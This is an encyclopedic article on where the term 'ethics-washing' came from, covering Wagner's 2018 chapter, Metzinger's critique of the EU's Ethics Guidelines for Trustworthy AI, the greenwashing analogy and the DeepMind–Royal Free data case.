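# The origins of the ethics-washing charge: Wagner, Metzinger and the comparison with greenwashing

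## Where the word came from

Ethics-washing is the charge that a show of ethics hides poor conduct or takes the place of binding rules. People make it mostly about artificial intelligence (AI) and mostly against technology companies, but sometimes against governments. The earliest known use of the word in print is in Ben Wagner's book chapter *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018). It reached a wider public through Thomas Metzinger's *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), a newspaper article attacking ethics guidelines he had helped write for the European Commission.

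The charge of ethics-washing has two senses, which can differ widely. In the misleading-claim sense, a firm's claims make it look more ethical than it is. Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants. Its brochure calls the product "fair by design" and mentions an ethics board, but the board has never met, and nobody at the firm has checked whether the software marks down older applicants.

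Suppose a parliament is drafting a law requiring independent testing of hiring software. The firms that sell the software offer a code of ethics and a two-year public dialogue about fairness instead, and the parliament shelves the bill. Even if no firm has lied and every firm keeps every promise in the code, job applicants have lost a protection they could have enforced. This is the substitute-for-law sense of ethics-washing, in which ethical debates or codes delay, weaken or replace regulation.

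A company can try to regulate itself while also putting on a show of ethical behavior, and critics often don't distinguish the two. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, noted that people in technology policy had come to identify the word "ethics" with both companies' efforts to regulate themselves and "shallow appearances of ethical behavior".

### Whitewash, greenwash

Whitewash is a cheap lime paint that covers a dirty wall without cleaning it, and English speakers have long used the word for covering up a wrong. "Greenwashing" adapts the word to environmental claims. The management scholars Delmas and Burbano (2011) describe it as misleading consumers about a firm's environmental performance or the environmental benefits of a product or service. On their account, a firm that greenwashes both performs badly on the environment and speaks well of its performance. They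 cite a survey by TerraChoice, which found at least one of its "Seven Sins of Greenwashing" in over 95 per cent of the products it examined in 2008 and 2009. Scholars have still not agreed on one definition, according to *Mapping the greenwashing research landscape* (2025), a review of 97 articles, but most definitions involve making an organisation or product look better for the environment than it is.

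The word "greenwashing" is usually traced to Jay Westerveld, an American environmentalist and field biologist. According to *A comprehensive guide to greenwashing phenomena, contexts, and trends* (Gatti, Conti and Seele, 2025), he was in Samoa studying tooth-billed pigeons and stopped at a resort in Fiji to surf. A card in his room asked guests to save the planet by reusing their towels, while the hotel was putting up new buildings with little regard for the land around it. Westerveld wrote a 1986 essay about the contrast, "It all comes out in the greenwash".

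The story is famous but thinly documented. It rests mainly on an interview that Westerveld gave in 2011, 25 years after the event, in which he recalled that the word "just came to me" and was "kind of like whitewashing". Gatti and colleagues cite a 2022 article for the essay instead of the 1986 text, and they date the first use to 1986 on one page and to the early 1980s on another. NRDC's *What Is Greenwashing?*, from an American environmental group, repeats the Fiji story as fact. Reicin (2024), who heads an American organisation for industry self-regulation, is more careful. He opens with "It has been said" and says that Westerveld popularised the word, not that he invented it. Westerveld is the most likely source and 1986 the most likely date, but the evidence is largely his own memory and does not rule out an earlier user.

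Whoever coined "greenwashing", others copied the pattern. Reicin lists pinkwashing, bluewashing, healthwashing and carewashing among its descendants, and Gatti and colleagues cover the family in a chapter of nearly a hundred pages. Ethics-washing is another descendant. *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (Harcourt, 2026) describes the word as trickling into a channel "already worn smooth" by greenwashing and whitewashing. "AI washing" is easily confused with ethics-washing, but it usually means overstating what a product's AI can do. In 2024, for example, two American investment advisers paid $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false statements about their use of AI.

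### Many principles, no AI law

From about 2016, companies, governments, universities and campaign groups began publishing principles for ethical AI. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that monitors automated decision-making, started a systematic search for them in May 2019. By October it had found 109 sets of guidelines from 95 bodies, according to an article in the journal of FIfF, a German association of computing professionals. The author complained that the field produced much talk and little practice, and that firms were treating long-standing questions of corporate social responsibility as brand new.

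Google's principles are typical of such guidelines. They state that AI should be socially beneficial, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, and be built and tested for safety. In March 2019 the company announced an outside council to advise on applying them, then dissolved it nine days later after objections to its membership. Ethics had also become a job. According to AI Myths' *Ethics guidelines will save us*, the consultancy KPMG put "AI ethicist" fifth on its 2019 list of the AI hires that companies needed.

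None of these documents was law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect on 25 May 2018, covered the personal data that many AI systems use, but neither the EU nor the United States had a general law on AI. In place of such a law there was mostly self-regulation, meaning rules that an industry writes for itself and no court or agency enforces as law.

In Europe the contrast with law was sharper because of fundamental rights. These are the rights in the EU's Charter, including privacy, data protection and freedom from discrimination, and a person can invoke them in law. The applicant whom the hiring software marked down for her age can go to court, which can order a remedy, if she has a legal right against age discrimination, but she can only complain to the company if all she has is the word "fairness" in its code of ethics. Wagner bases his argument on that difference.

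### The first uses, in order

"Ethics shopping" came before "ethics-washing". In March 2018 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, warned in a statement on AI and robotics that a patchwork of regulation could lead to "ethics shopping". By this it meant moving the development and use of AI to regions with lower ethical standards. The passage did not mention washing, but people soon began using the two terms together.

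Wagner credits the term "ethics-washing" to Chris Marsden, at a seminar in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. The credit is in the first footnote of Wagner's chapter, attached to the word in the title, and links to a video of the seminar at one hour, eight minutes and twenty seconds. The Foundation for Information Policy Research, a British body that works on surveillance and digital rights, held the seminar at the university's Computer Laboratory to mark its twentieth birthday. AI ethics was not a theme of the event, and the programme from FIPR (2018) lists three panels, on encryption, health data and "personalised warfare".

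Nearly everything known about the remark comes from that footnote. Two people who spoke at the seminar also wrote about it, but neither recorded what Marsden said. The live blog on Light Blue Touchpaper, a Cambridge computer-security site, omits a panel its writer sat on and the closing discussion he chaired, and refers readers to the video for both. Marsden probably spoke in one of those sessions, since he is not among the speakers the blog summarises. Grossman (2018), in *The three IPs*, does not mention him either. Wagner credits him with the word but does not quote him or say that he invented it.

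Marsden's interests at the time make the substitute-for-law sense more likely. He was a professor of internet law at the University of Sussex, and eighteen days before the seminar he had submitted evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into whether to regulate the internet. His *written evidence (IRN0080)* mainly distinguishes self-regulation from co-regulation, in which an industry writes its rules with the state's backing. He had once built a "Beaufort scale" for the European Commission that measured how much pressure government put on the industry. It ran from zero, where engineers set technical standards entirely among themselves, to twelve, where a statute requires the industry to regulate "or else". Marsden thought that the pressure was increasing. He spent that month asking how much force stood behind voluntary rules, so he had an obvious use for the word in this sense. This is a guess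 from context, because "ethics-washing" does not appear in the evidence.

Wagner, then an assistant professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, put the word into print later in 2018, in a volume on the profiling of European citizens. It occurs once in the title and twice in the body, both times beside "ethics shopping". He never defines it, but the chapter is clearly about ethics as a way around regulation. *Ethics Washing Is When Ethics is A Substitute for Regulation*, a summary by DataEthics, quotes a passage in slightly different wording, so the text seems to have existed in more than one version. No earlier printed use has been found, but this is weak evidence that his was the first, since anyone who knew "greenwashing" could have formed the word independently.

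The first known definition came from Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the Commission's 52-member High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. Metzinger (2019) presented it in slides for a European Parliament event on 19 March, the day before the group was due to deliver its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. The slide headed "Ethics-washing" described cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Another slide defined "ethics-shopping" by quoting the European Group on Ethics. Wagner's subtitle pairs the same two terms, and Metzinger may well have read the chapter, but the slides cite neither Wagner nor Marsden.

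The Commission presented the Guidelines on 8 April. Metzinger's article had appeared in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* by 9 April, when Haggstrom (2019) recommended it to his blog's readers in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. By 18 April, Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) had reported Metzinger's view that corporations had created an "industry" of ethics washing. At the end of the year, Bietti described the practice as "on the rise" and could expect readers to know the name.

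### Mistaken credits

Because many readers met the word in Metzinger's article, some assumed he had coined it. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, an early report on the Guidelines, says that he "refers to this practice as 'ethics washing'", which is accurate but easy to misread. You On AI Field Guide's *Ethics Washing*, a web glossary, says he coined the term by analogy to greenwashing. AI Myths dates the coinage to the backlash of 2019. The last two accounts put the coinage too late, since Marsden's remark precedes Metzinger's slides by almost ten months and Wagner's chapter came out the year before the slides.

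The word "machinewashing", a term for misleading conduct about the ethics of AI systems, does not appear in Wagner's chapter, although some scholars of business ethics name him as the first to coin it. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab used it in 2019, in a *Boston Globe* article about technology companies whose publicity created an illusion of change. They wrote "Call it 'machinewashing'", which suggests that they believed they were coining the term.

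Wagner took the term from speech into print, credited the speaker and tied it to an argument about law. Metzinger defined it and gave it credibility, because he had been present while the Guidelines were being developed.

Wagner never mentions greenwashing. Metzinger does not mention it in his slides, and the phrase that accompanied his article was "ethical white-washing", the older metaphor. The web address of the German version contains "Ethik-Waschmaschinen" (ethics washing machines), which suggests a joke about laundry more than a theory about corporate environmental claims. In another passage, reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he calls ethics debates "elegant public decorations" for an investment strategy. Both men could expect readers to think of greenwashing, and Marsden may have drawn the comparison aloud, but the documents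 do not show that anyone based the early charge on it.

Other writers made the explicit comparison with greenwashing, and it tends to shift the meaning towards misleading claims. The MIT researchers presented machinewashing as a new form of greenwashing and objected to the false impressions it creates. Harcourt traces ethics-washing through greenwashing to whitewashing. He defines it as seeming to take an ethical worry about AI seriously and then dismissing it with "a meaningless kitemark" (a kitemark is a British seal of product quality), and he likens it to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor. Legislation has no part in this sense of the word, whereas Wagner and Metzinger were writing about regulation that had not arrived.

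## Wagner's argument: ethics as a way around regulation

Wagner calls his chapter, which is five pages long including the references, a "provocation". The term "ethics washing" was already in print, but Wagner added an argument about law. Delacroix and Wagner (2021), in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, cite a report on Facebook by the Irish consultancy Castlebridge, titled "New paradigm or ethics washing?" They date the report to 2016, two years before both Wagner's chapter and Marsden's remark in Cambridge.

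### From soft option to self-regulation

Wagner begins with policymakers who agree that "something must be done" about technology but cannot agree on what. Ethics suits both those who are unable to regulate and those who are unwilling, because a set of principles looks like a concrete policy but requires no new statute. It also suits companies, since it gives structure and meaning to the self-regulation they already practise. The rest of the argument depends on the premise that a framework meant to make people do more than the law requires can also give them an opportunity to ignore the law. When they use it that way, ethics takes over the role of voluntary codes and becomes "the new 'industry self-regulation.'"

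Wagner blames governments as well as companies, since a company's ethics code can take the place of a law only if a government allows it.

Wagner's evidence for a general trend is slight. He points to the Internet Governance Forum, where people discuss internet governance but have no means of implementing their conclusions. He also cites two proposals for an international body that would identify who was behind a cyberattack. Microsoft's proposal gave states a minor role, and one from the RAND Corporation left them out. In these examples, people sideline the state, but as he describes them, ethics plays no part. He also doesn't name a bill that a parliament dropped because of an ethics code. He makes it plausible that ethics can displace law, but he doesn't show how often it does.

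Someone who took Wagner's slogan about self-regulation at face value might conclude that ethics is worthless. Bietti calls this kind of dismissal "ethics bashing" and traces it to three misunderstandings. Critics treat moral philosophy as a communications strategy or a façade. They treat it as an alternative to political representation and organising, as though people had to choose. And they dismiss it as too abstract for problems that need practical answers. For Bietti, ethics is a way of inquiring into which policy is best, and people can use it to judge self-regulation inadequate. Her objection applies more to Wagner's slogan than to his chapter, where he grants that many people in technology ethics think "long and hard" about it and holds that law and ethics can each improve behaviour. He closes by complaining that ethics itself suffers when people use it as a substitute for law.

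### "Potential" rights

Wagner's main example is a government body, the European Commission. In April 2018 it announced that it would base draft ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and would also build on the statement that the European Group on Ethics had issued in March. Wagner found this confusing. He asked why the Commission, if it wanted people to respect the Charter, did not simply call for its implementation. The ethics group's principles also differed from the Charter. They covered human dignity and added sustainability, but left out freedom of assembly and cultural rights.

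Wagner's deeper worry is that a right loses its legal remedy when it is rewritten as ethics. He calls rights in this weakened form "potential fundamental rights".

The Commission had hinted at stricter regulation without saying what would trigger it. Wagner inferred that companies would have to violate the potential rights frequently and publicly before the Commission would turn them into real ones. The implication is deliberately absurd, since a company that wanted strong rights would have a reason to keep violating the weak ones.

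Wagner was right that the trigger was missing, since the European Commission's plan promised to review existing law "if necessary" but gave no test of necessity. But he went too far in saying that nobody could claim the rights, because ethics guidelines do not repeal statutes. The General Data Protection Regulation, in force from the following month, gave people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions and, with exceptions, a right not to be subject to decisions made by machine alone. A job applicant rejected by hiring software kept those rights whatever the guidelines contained. She could not claim anything the guidelines promised beyond existing law, and "potential" describes those extra promises well.

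The claim that violations must come first is a prediction, and it looks doubtful. By 2020 there was a case for legislation on other grounds. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *European framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020) recommends common EU law on the ethics of AI because it would boost the internal market and give Europe a "first mover" advantage. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Scandals may also have played a part, which a study of economic benefits could easily leave out, but legislators had reasons to act that did not depend on a record of violations.

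After the expert group published a draft, Wagner restated his complaint more strongly. He and Delacroix objected that the draft reduced fundamental rights to principles such as "do good" and "do no harm", which leave out most of the legal meaning of a right like freedom of expression. This objection holds even if the original rights remain in force, because an engineer who works from the simplified version may never look at the law.

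### Two meanings of ethics-shopping

Wagner misreads the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies in citing it as acknowledging a danger of "ethics shopping" in the Commission's approach. The group's *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* (2018) dates from 9 March, before the April plan, and criticises the lack of a harmonised European approach. The group urged the Commission to launch a common process and to look into whether new regulatory instruments were needed, so it wanted shared guidelines as part of the remedy.

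Ethics-shopping in the group's sense means moving somewhere laxer. *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (Floridi, 2019) defines it as choosing, adapting or revising principles to justify existing behaviour after the fact, and treats relocation as a "geographical variation" of it. Floridi counted more than 70 available codes from the previous two years. A firm can stay where it is and adopt one that fits what it already does, perhaps because the code doesn't mention age discrimination.

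Wagner cites the ethics group on "ethics shopping", but he mostly uses the term as Floridi does, to mean firms choosing their own principles. When he returns to the term, he asks how anyone can tell the many ethical frameworks apart, which is a question about choosing between documents. He and Floridi disagreed about the remedy. Floridi, a member of the expert group, thought the finished Guidelines would make shopping harder because everyone in the EU could now sign up to one public standard. That addresses the problem of firms choosing their own principles, but it does not help a person who wants to take a firm to court.

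### The six criteria and the Royal Free records

Wagner does not want to do away with ethical frameworks. He wants to separate "thick" ones from "thin" ones, and he sets six minimum criteria for a thick approach, whether it speaks of ethics or of human rights:

1. All relevant stakeholders take part, early and regularly.
2. There is a mechanism for external, independent oversight, which need not be public.
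3. Decision-making is transparent about the reasons for decisions.
4. There is a stable, non-arbitrary list of standards, with a plausible justification for selecting some values and rights over others.
5. Ethics does not substitute for fundamental rights or human rights.
6. A clear statement explains how the commitments relate to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict.

Wagner's corporate example is DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014. He describes a conference panel at which a member of its ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved. She blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. He concludes that DeepMind fails many of his criteria but does not go through them.

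The data came from the Royal Free, a London hospital trust in the National Health Service. Its clinicians approached DeepMind in 2015, and together they tested Streams, an app that alerts staff to acute kidney injury. This is a sudden and often symptomless failure of the kidneys. The app displayed alerts from a standard health-service algorithm and used no machine learning. In October and November 2015, the trust transferred identifiable records covering five years.

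In July 2017 the UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ruled that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act. One reason, according to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), was that the trust had not adequately informed patients about the test. A law firm's note, HSF Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017), reports that the trust breached at least four data protection principles. The ICO did not rule against DeepMind. Lawyers for the company's own reviewers had concluded that DeepMind was only a "data processor", which handles data on another body's behalf, and that the legal duties lay with the trust as "data controller".

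DeepMind fails on early participation. It involved clinicians from the start but not patients, and DeepMind (2017) acknowledged that it should have engaged with patients "much earlier". Its programme for patients began in September 2016, about ten months after the transfer.

The project had no independent oversight when the records were transferred. In 2016 DeepMind set up a panel of nine outsiders, and the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) describes unusual freedoms: almost unrestricted access, no secrecy agreement, control of its own agenda and a budget of £50,000 to hire experts of its choice. The head of the Royal Statistical Society, in comments to the Science Media Centre, urged other companies to copy the model. But DeepMind picked the panel's members and paid its costs. The panel's influence came from publicity and advice, and its chair hoped that the company would "respond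 constructively".

The panel used little of that freedom when it came to the 1.6 million records. Its lawyers had concluded that the legal duties lay with the trust, so it declined to comment further on data protection during the test, though it promised to return to the matter after the ICO's ruling. The privacy group medConfidential accused the panel of avoiding everything DeepMind had done wrong. Stopping there was odd for an ethics panel that wanted to hold DeepMind to a higher standard than other companies. Even so, DeepMind arguably meets this requirement from 2016 onward, because Wagner asks for a mechanism but does not require it to have the power to halt a project or punish anyone.

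DeepMind did better on transparency, but only afterwards, when it published its contracts with few redactions. The reviewers praised it for this. But Wagner asks for the reasons behind decisions, and a contract records only what the parties agreed. DeepMind conceded that the 2015 agreement could have been much more detailed. In 2018 the reviewers were still asking it to explain how it made its money, according to Digital Health's *Deepmind Health should be 'more transparent about business model'* (2018).

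In June 2018, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) set out twelve principles, ranging from privacy to reasonable profit, and DeepMind agreed that the panel would judge it against them. The principles came far too late to apply to the transfer, and they were still too new to be called stable when Wagner was writing. They partly meet his demand for a statement about law. One requires the company to obey "the letter and the spirit" of legislation, and the panel explained that the list as a whole goes beyond legal requirements. None of the twelve covers a conflict, such as when the law makes the hospital responsible but the company can see that patients do not know what is happening.

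The criterion that matters most to Wagner's thesis, that ethics must not substitute for rights, is the hardest to apply to the DeepMind case. There was no ethics panel when DeepMind received the records, and the regulator later enforced the law. The DeepMind employee was also closer to the legal position than Wagner's account suggests, because the body at fault was a hospital trust, which is a public body, though not the government. Her answer still avoided the moral question of whether DeepMind should have accepted the data. If the case is ethics-washing, it is so in the sense of making a misleading claim, and it is a poor example of ethics replacing law.

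The law was also less strict than Wagner's contrast implies. The ICO asked the trust to sign an undertaking to find a proper legal basis, assess the effects on privacy and commission an audit. It imposed no fine, and Streams could keep using the data, as A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* explains. The trust published the audit in June 2018. Legal enforcement led to a formal finding of fault and a follow-up, which the ethics panel had not achieved, but it gave patients no say over records that had already been transferred.

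### Principles, professions and penalties

Wagner demands a stable list of standards, but van Maanen (2022) argues in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* that lists of principles invite abuse. His reason is that companies put more effort into producing guidelines than into enforcing them, and can pick the principles that restrict them least. He draws on the experience of Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who served on an American commission on research with human subjects. Its members could usually agree on what to do in a specific case, and disagreed only when they turned to general principles. Van Maanen therefore wants ethicists to begin with questions about particular situations. At the Royal Free, they might have asked why testing a kidney alert required five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million people, a question that none of the twelve principles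 raises so directly.

Sætra (2023), in *Against the Conflation of Corporate Strategy, Ethics, and the Politics of AI*, replied that van Maanen was blaming a discipline for the behaviour of companies. Much academic work on AI ethics has nothing to do with checklists, and firms that need usable guidance will reduce any philosophy to a short list. If they then ignore the list, it is probably because they have no incentive to follow it, and providing one is a job for politics. Sætra is more convincing about the cause, since a company with no reason to change can ignore a good question as easily as a good principle. His division between scholarship and corporate strategy is harder to maintain because, as the researcher Jaana Parviainen observes in DIGIt0's *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, everyone in the debate now uses the same terminology.

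By 2021 Wagner had moved from sorting ethics frameworks to asking who should enforce them. He and Delacroix, a specialist in law and ethics, call ethics the law's "critical best friend" and reject the idea that ethics and regulation compete for the same role. Their model is British medicine, where a test from a 1957 case gives professional standards legal weight. Under that test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors accepts the practice as proper. They want similar professional bodies for people who work with AI and data, with penalties that include expulsion. They complain that the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, says that violating its code is inconsistent with membership but doesn't make clear whether violators are expelled.

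The 2018 criterion on oversight lacked penalties. Delacroix and Wagner adopt a definition of accountability in which people must explain their conduct to a forum that can question and judge them, and may then face consequences. DeepMind's panel could ask questions and pass judgement, but it relied on the company to act on what it found. Wagner remained critical of self-regulation, and he and Delacroix insist that professional bodies need robust binding law alongside them.

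When Quebec considered licensing computing work in 2019, Delacroix and Wagner thought the bill much too broad and preferred to start with a few high-risk uses, such as data tools for election campaigns. But even a well-drawn licence applies mainly to individuals, which leaves a gap in the proposal. The first Royal Free agreement was between a hospital trust and Google's British subsidiary, so it is hard to say whom a professional body would have expelled for it.

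## Metzinger's charge against the EU guidelines

Wagner had doubted the Commission's plan for ethics guidelines before anyone wrote them. Metzinger helped write the guidelines, and he bases much of his case on what he saw inside the expert group.

### A definition that depends on purpose

In his slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger defines ethics-washing only as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, postpone or avoid regulation, deter people from making it, or substitute for it. A firm that lies about its fairness tests meets this definition only if it lies to delay or avoid regulation.

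The definition is not limited to any particular actor. In a speech that April, Metzinger blamed corporations, but he also told AlgorithmWatch that politicians sometimes cultivate ethics as a substitute for regulation. The definition also doesn't require the debate to have any effect. A lobbyist who sets up an ethics forum to stall a bill is ethics-washing even if parliament passes the bill on time, whereas a university that runs a sincere debate is not, even if the debate lasts so long that ministers put off a bill. Anyone making the charge has to prove that somebody organised or cultivated the debate to hold off regulation. Evidence of actual delay helps, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

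The Guidelines' defenders accept that purpose matters. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Smuha (2019), a lawyer who coordinated the expert group at the Commission, also defines ethics-washing by its "specific aim" of avoiding binding rules. She disagrees with Metzinger far more about what happened than about what the word means.

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had already denied any such purpose. Its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published on 18 December 2018, stated that the text was not intended as a "substitute" for regulation or to "deter" anyone from creating it. Metzinger's definition contains the same two words, so he may have written it as a retort. The disclaimer is weak evidence of the group's intentions, because a group that was stalling would have included it too.

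Metzinger's definition is difficult to apply to this debate because the Commission organised it, not the companies, and also asked the same group for recommendations on policy and law. The debate fits his definition only if the Commission wanted to delay legislation or the companies cultivated the debate for that purpose once they had joined the group.

### Who sat in the group

Metzinger's slides list 23 of the 52 experts as coming from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and note that only four were philosophers. AlgorithmWatch also counts 23 from companies, and reaches 26 by adding three trade associations. It then counts ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights, but that cannot be right if 19 of the experts were academics, because only seven places remain. The slides probably class the three trade associations as civil society.

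EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) gives a later count of 56 members: 26 business representatives, 21 academics, three public agencies and six civil society organisations. This larger total may include people who joined after the group started. Business held close to half the seats on either total.

Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, complained that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times in the expert group: through its own expert, through the trade association DigitalEurope, and through the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic specialist in data protection. According to EUobserver, internal documents show that the EU first planned for more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones. An EU spokesperson defended the mix of expertise and said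 the group's work was not only about ethics.

Smuha replies that the group adopted the Guidelines by consensus, so no set of stakeholders could impose its views on the others. Every member signed, including Metzinger, and nobody used the right to attach a dissenting opinion. But a consensus rule makes it easier to block a contested passage than to keep it, so companies that could not have written the Guidelines alone could still get a sentence removed by threatening to leave.

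Industry representatives lost at least one argument. When Google's representative proposed pasting part of the company's own ethics guidelines into the EU text, other members refused. Sabine Köszegi of the Vienna University of Technology said that nothing was wrong with Google's guidelines themselves, but that people were angry about the company's conduct.

### The missing red lines

Metzinger's best evidence concerns the red lines, the uses of AI that Europe would rule out whatever their benefits. The group asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to draw them up. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as in China, automatic facial identification, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

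The evidence for what happened next is mostly testimony. Metzinger told EUobserver that Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, instructed him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. He also said industry representatives threatened to leave if the word stayed. Pachl separately said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, had made sure "red lines" were removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to AlgorithmWatch. Two members therefore agree that industry pressed for the deletion, though both were on the losing side and only Metzinger describes the ultimatum.

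The drafts confirm the deletion but don't show who demanded it. Freshfields, a law firm that took part in the group's workshops, described an earlier leaked version in *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*. That version had a section headed "Red Lines for the application of AI", listing uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". In the December 2018 draft, the section had become "Critical concerns raised by AI", with a note that members had not agreed how far the listed uses raised concerns. The list of prohibitions had therefore been removed before the public consultation began.

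Some firm language remained in December. In its chapter on rights, the group wrote that citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government", but a few pages later it treated scoring as something to manage with transparency and, ideally, a chance to opt out. It also backed the European Parliament's call for a legally binding position on weapons.

The phrases "red lines" and "non-negotiable" do not appear in the final text, as AlgorithmWatch reported, but Smuha lists covert AI, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons among the concerns that remained. The group also added a passage on trade-offs, partly because respondents to the consultation wanted to know what to do when principles conflict. According to this passage, some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and a system should not go ahead "in that form" if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

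Metzinger therefore overstated his case when he told AlgorithmWatch that the document had no non-negotiable principles left. He concedes in his own slides that some situations allow no acceptable trade-off. But he did lose the list of uses that were ruled out, so a company developing face recognition could no longer check whether its product was on it and had to decide for itself whether it had reached an absolute limit. That is a serious loss in a voluntary document, because the company making the decision usually wants to sell the product.

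Whether this was ethics-washing is less clear, because weakening a code is different from using it to hold off a law. If the companies had expected the Guidelines to replace legislation, they would have had little reason to resist strict words in a document nobody could enforce. Their resistance makes more sense if they feared that red lines in the Guidelines would become legal prohibitions, although they may also have feared for their reputations.

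### Long-term risks and "conceptual nonsense"

The dispute over long-term risks is much weaker evidence against industry. The December draft had a subsection on artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents (systems that form moral judgements and act on them) and AI that repeatedly improves itself without supervision. The group called such developments improbable on current evidence but potentially very harmful, and proposed spending money to reduce the uncertainty. The final guidelines reduced the subsection to a footnote recording that some members took these risks seriously and many others found them unrealistic.

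AlgorithmWatch reports that in this dispute two ethicists, Luciano Floridi and Virginia Dignum, threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. They objected to the content, and the split was not between business and everyone else. Smuha writes that members argued about the issue until the last hour of the last meeting, and that the dividing lines often did not match the stakeholder groups. The consultation, which drew more than 500 commenters, produced the same division.

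Metzinger has not accepted this account. In *Applied ethics* (2025), he blames "overconfident experts and industrial lobbyists" for dismissing artificial consciousness in 2019, and adds that the topic is now everywhere. He has a point about the experts' confidence, but people who wrongly think a risk is far-fetched can leave it out in good faith.

Metzinger also called the idea of "trustworthy AI" "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy, though this complaint is not necessarily connected to ethics washing. He argued that an untrustworthy company or government with reliable AI would behave badly more effectively. The group responded in the final text that the phrase covers the people and processes around a system as well as the machine. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes the label harder to apply to an off-the-shelf product.

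Metzinger concluded from the conceptual point that the whole "trustworthy AI" story was really about developing markets. This does not follow, because people can choose a muddled slogan in good faith. He had better evidence for a commercial motive in the December draft, where the group openly hoped to use ethics to develop "a unique brand of AI". But selling products on their ethics is different from avoiding regulation, and Metzinger came to like the commercial argument himself. In a 2021 interview with Forschung & Lehre, *Geist aus der Flasche*, he suggested that ethically trustworthy technology could be Europe's selling point against American and Chinese competitors.

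### The best in the world, and what to do about it

Metzinger called the Guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best text in the world on the subject. In a passage that Haggstrom quotes, he praised their legal basis in European values as "excellent" and said that the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies had been destroyed. This praise is consistent with the charge, since even a good document can be used to postpone a law, but it rules out the cruder accusation that the Guidelines were empty.

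He proposed taking the debate away from industry and giving it to universities. He wanted 12.5 per cent of the investment to pay for a European ethics hub and an education network across the continent's universities. The expert group later proposed 720 professorships in AI ethics. Metzinger sat in the group for the European University Association, so he was asking for money for the institutions he represented. The proposal also fits his diagnosis badly. In his slides he demands binding, enforceable rules with full democratic legitimacy, and a longer academic debate does not help to bring them about unless legislators act in the meantime. He did look to the incoming Commission to draw the red lines that the group had dropped.

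Universities also took industry money. The Technical University of Munich had accepted $7.5 million from Facebook for an AI ethics centre, and Metzinger said this had greatly damaged the university's reputation. Christoph Lütge, the centre's head, told Times Higher Education that the centre had "no obligation" to the company, and that the outcome is what counts in ethics, even if the donor's motives are questionable.

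The same question arose about several members of the expert group. EUobserver found that at least nine of the academics and civil society representatives belonged to institutions with funding ties to big technology companies. Floridi's laboratory at Oxford received money from Google and Microsoft, and he joined Google's short-lived advisory council while he was in the expert group. Andrea Renda, another member who defended the Guidelines, held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe. Floridi said he worked with full academic freedom, and Renda said Google had no part in his selection and never interfered.

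But the digital rights group Access Now also took money from technology companies, and it pushed for regulation and red lines. Köszegi's university was on EUobserver's list too, but she was among those who objected to Google's text. Bergmann worked for a company but helped draft the prohibitions. Funding is therefore a poor guide to which side a member took. It may still bias the field as a whole, as Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Toronto suggests, because academics critical of technology companies are less likely to apply for posts that those companies fund.

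Floridi defended the Guidelines as a shared public standard, and Renda (2019), in *Europe's Quest For Ethics In Artificial Intelligence*, stressed that organisations would test the principles in a large pilot, with the hope of making them a global standard. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019, and the group presented a revised assessment list in July 2020. The pilot and revised list answer the complaint that the Guidelines were too abstract to use, but the list is a self-assessment checklist, so it does not meet Metzinger's demand for binding rules.

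### Did the law come late?

Metzinger's charge implies that somebody was trying to delay legislation. The most direct sign of delay is from November 2018, when the group suspended its discussion of laws because it feared it would not finish the Guidelines in time. AlgorithmWatch observed that the pause suited DigitalEurope, which saw little need for stricter laws and whose head shared responsibility with Pachl for drafting the recommendations. Work on ethics plainly displaced work on law in this instance, but the delay seems to have been short. In December the group expected to deliver its recommendations in May 2019, and it published them on 26 June.

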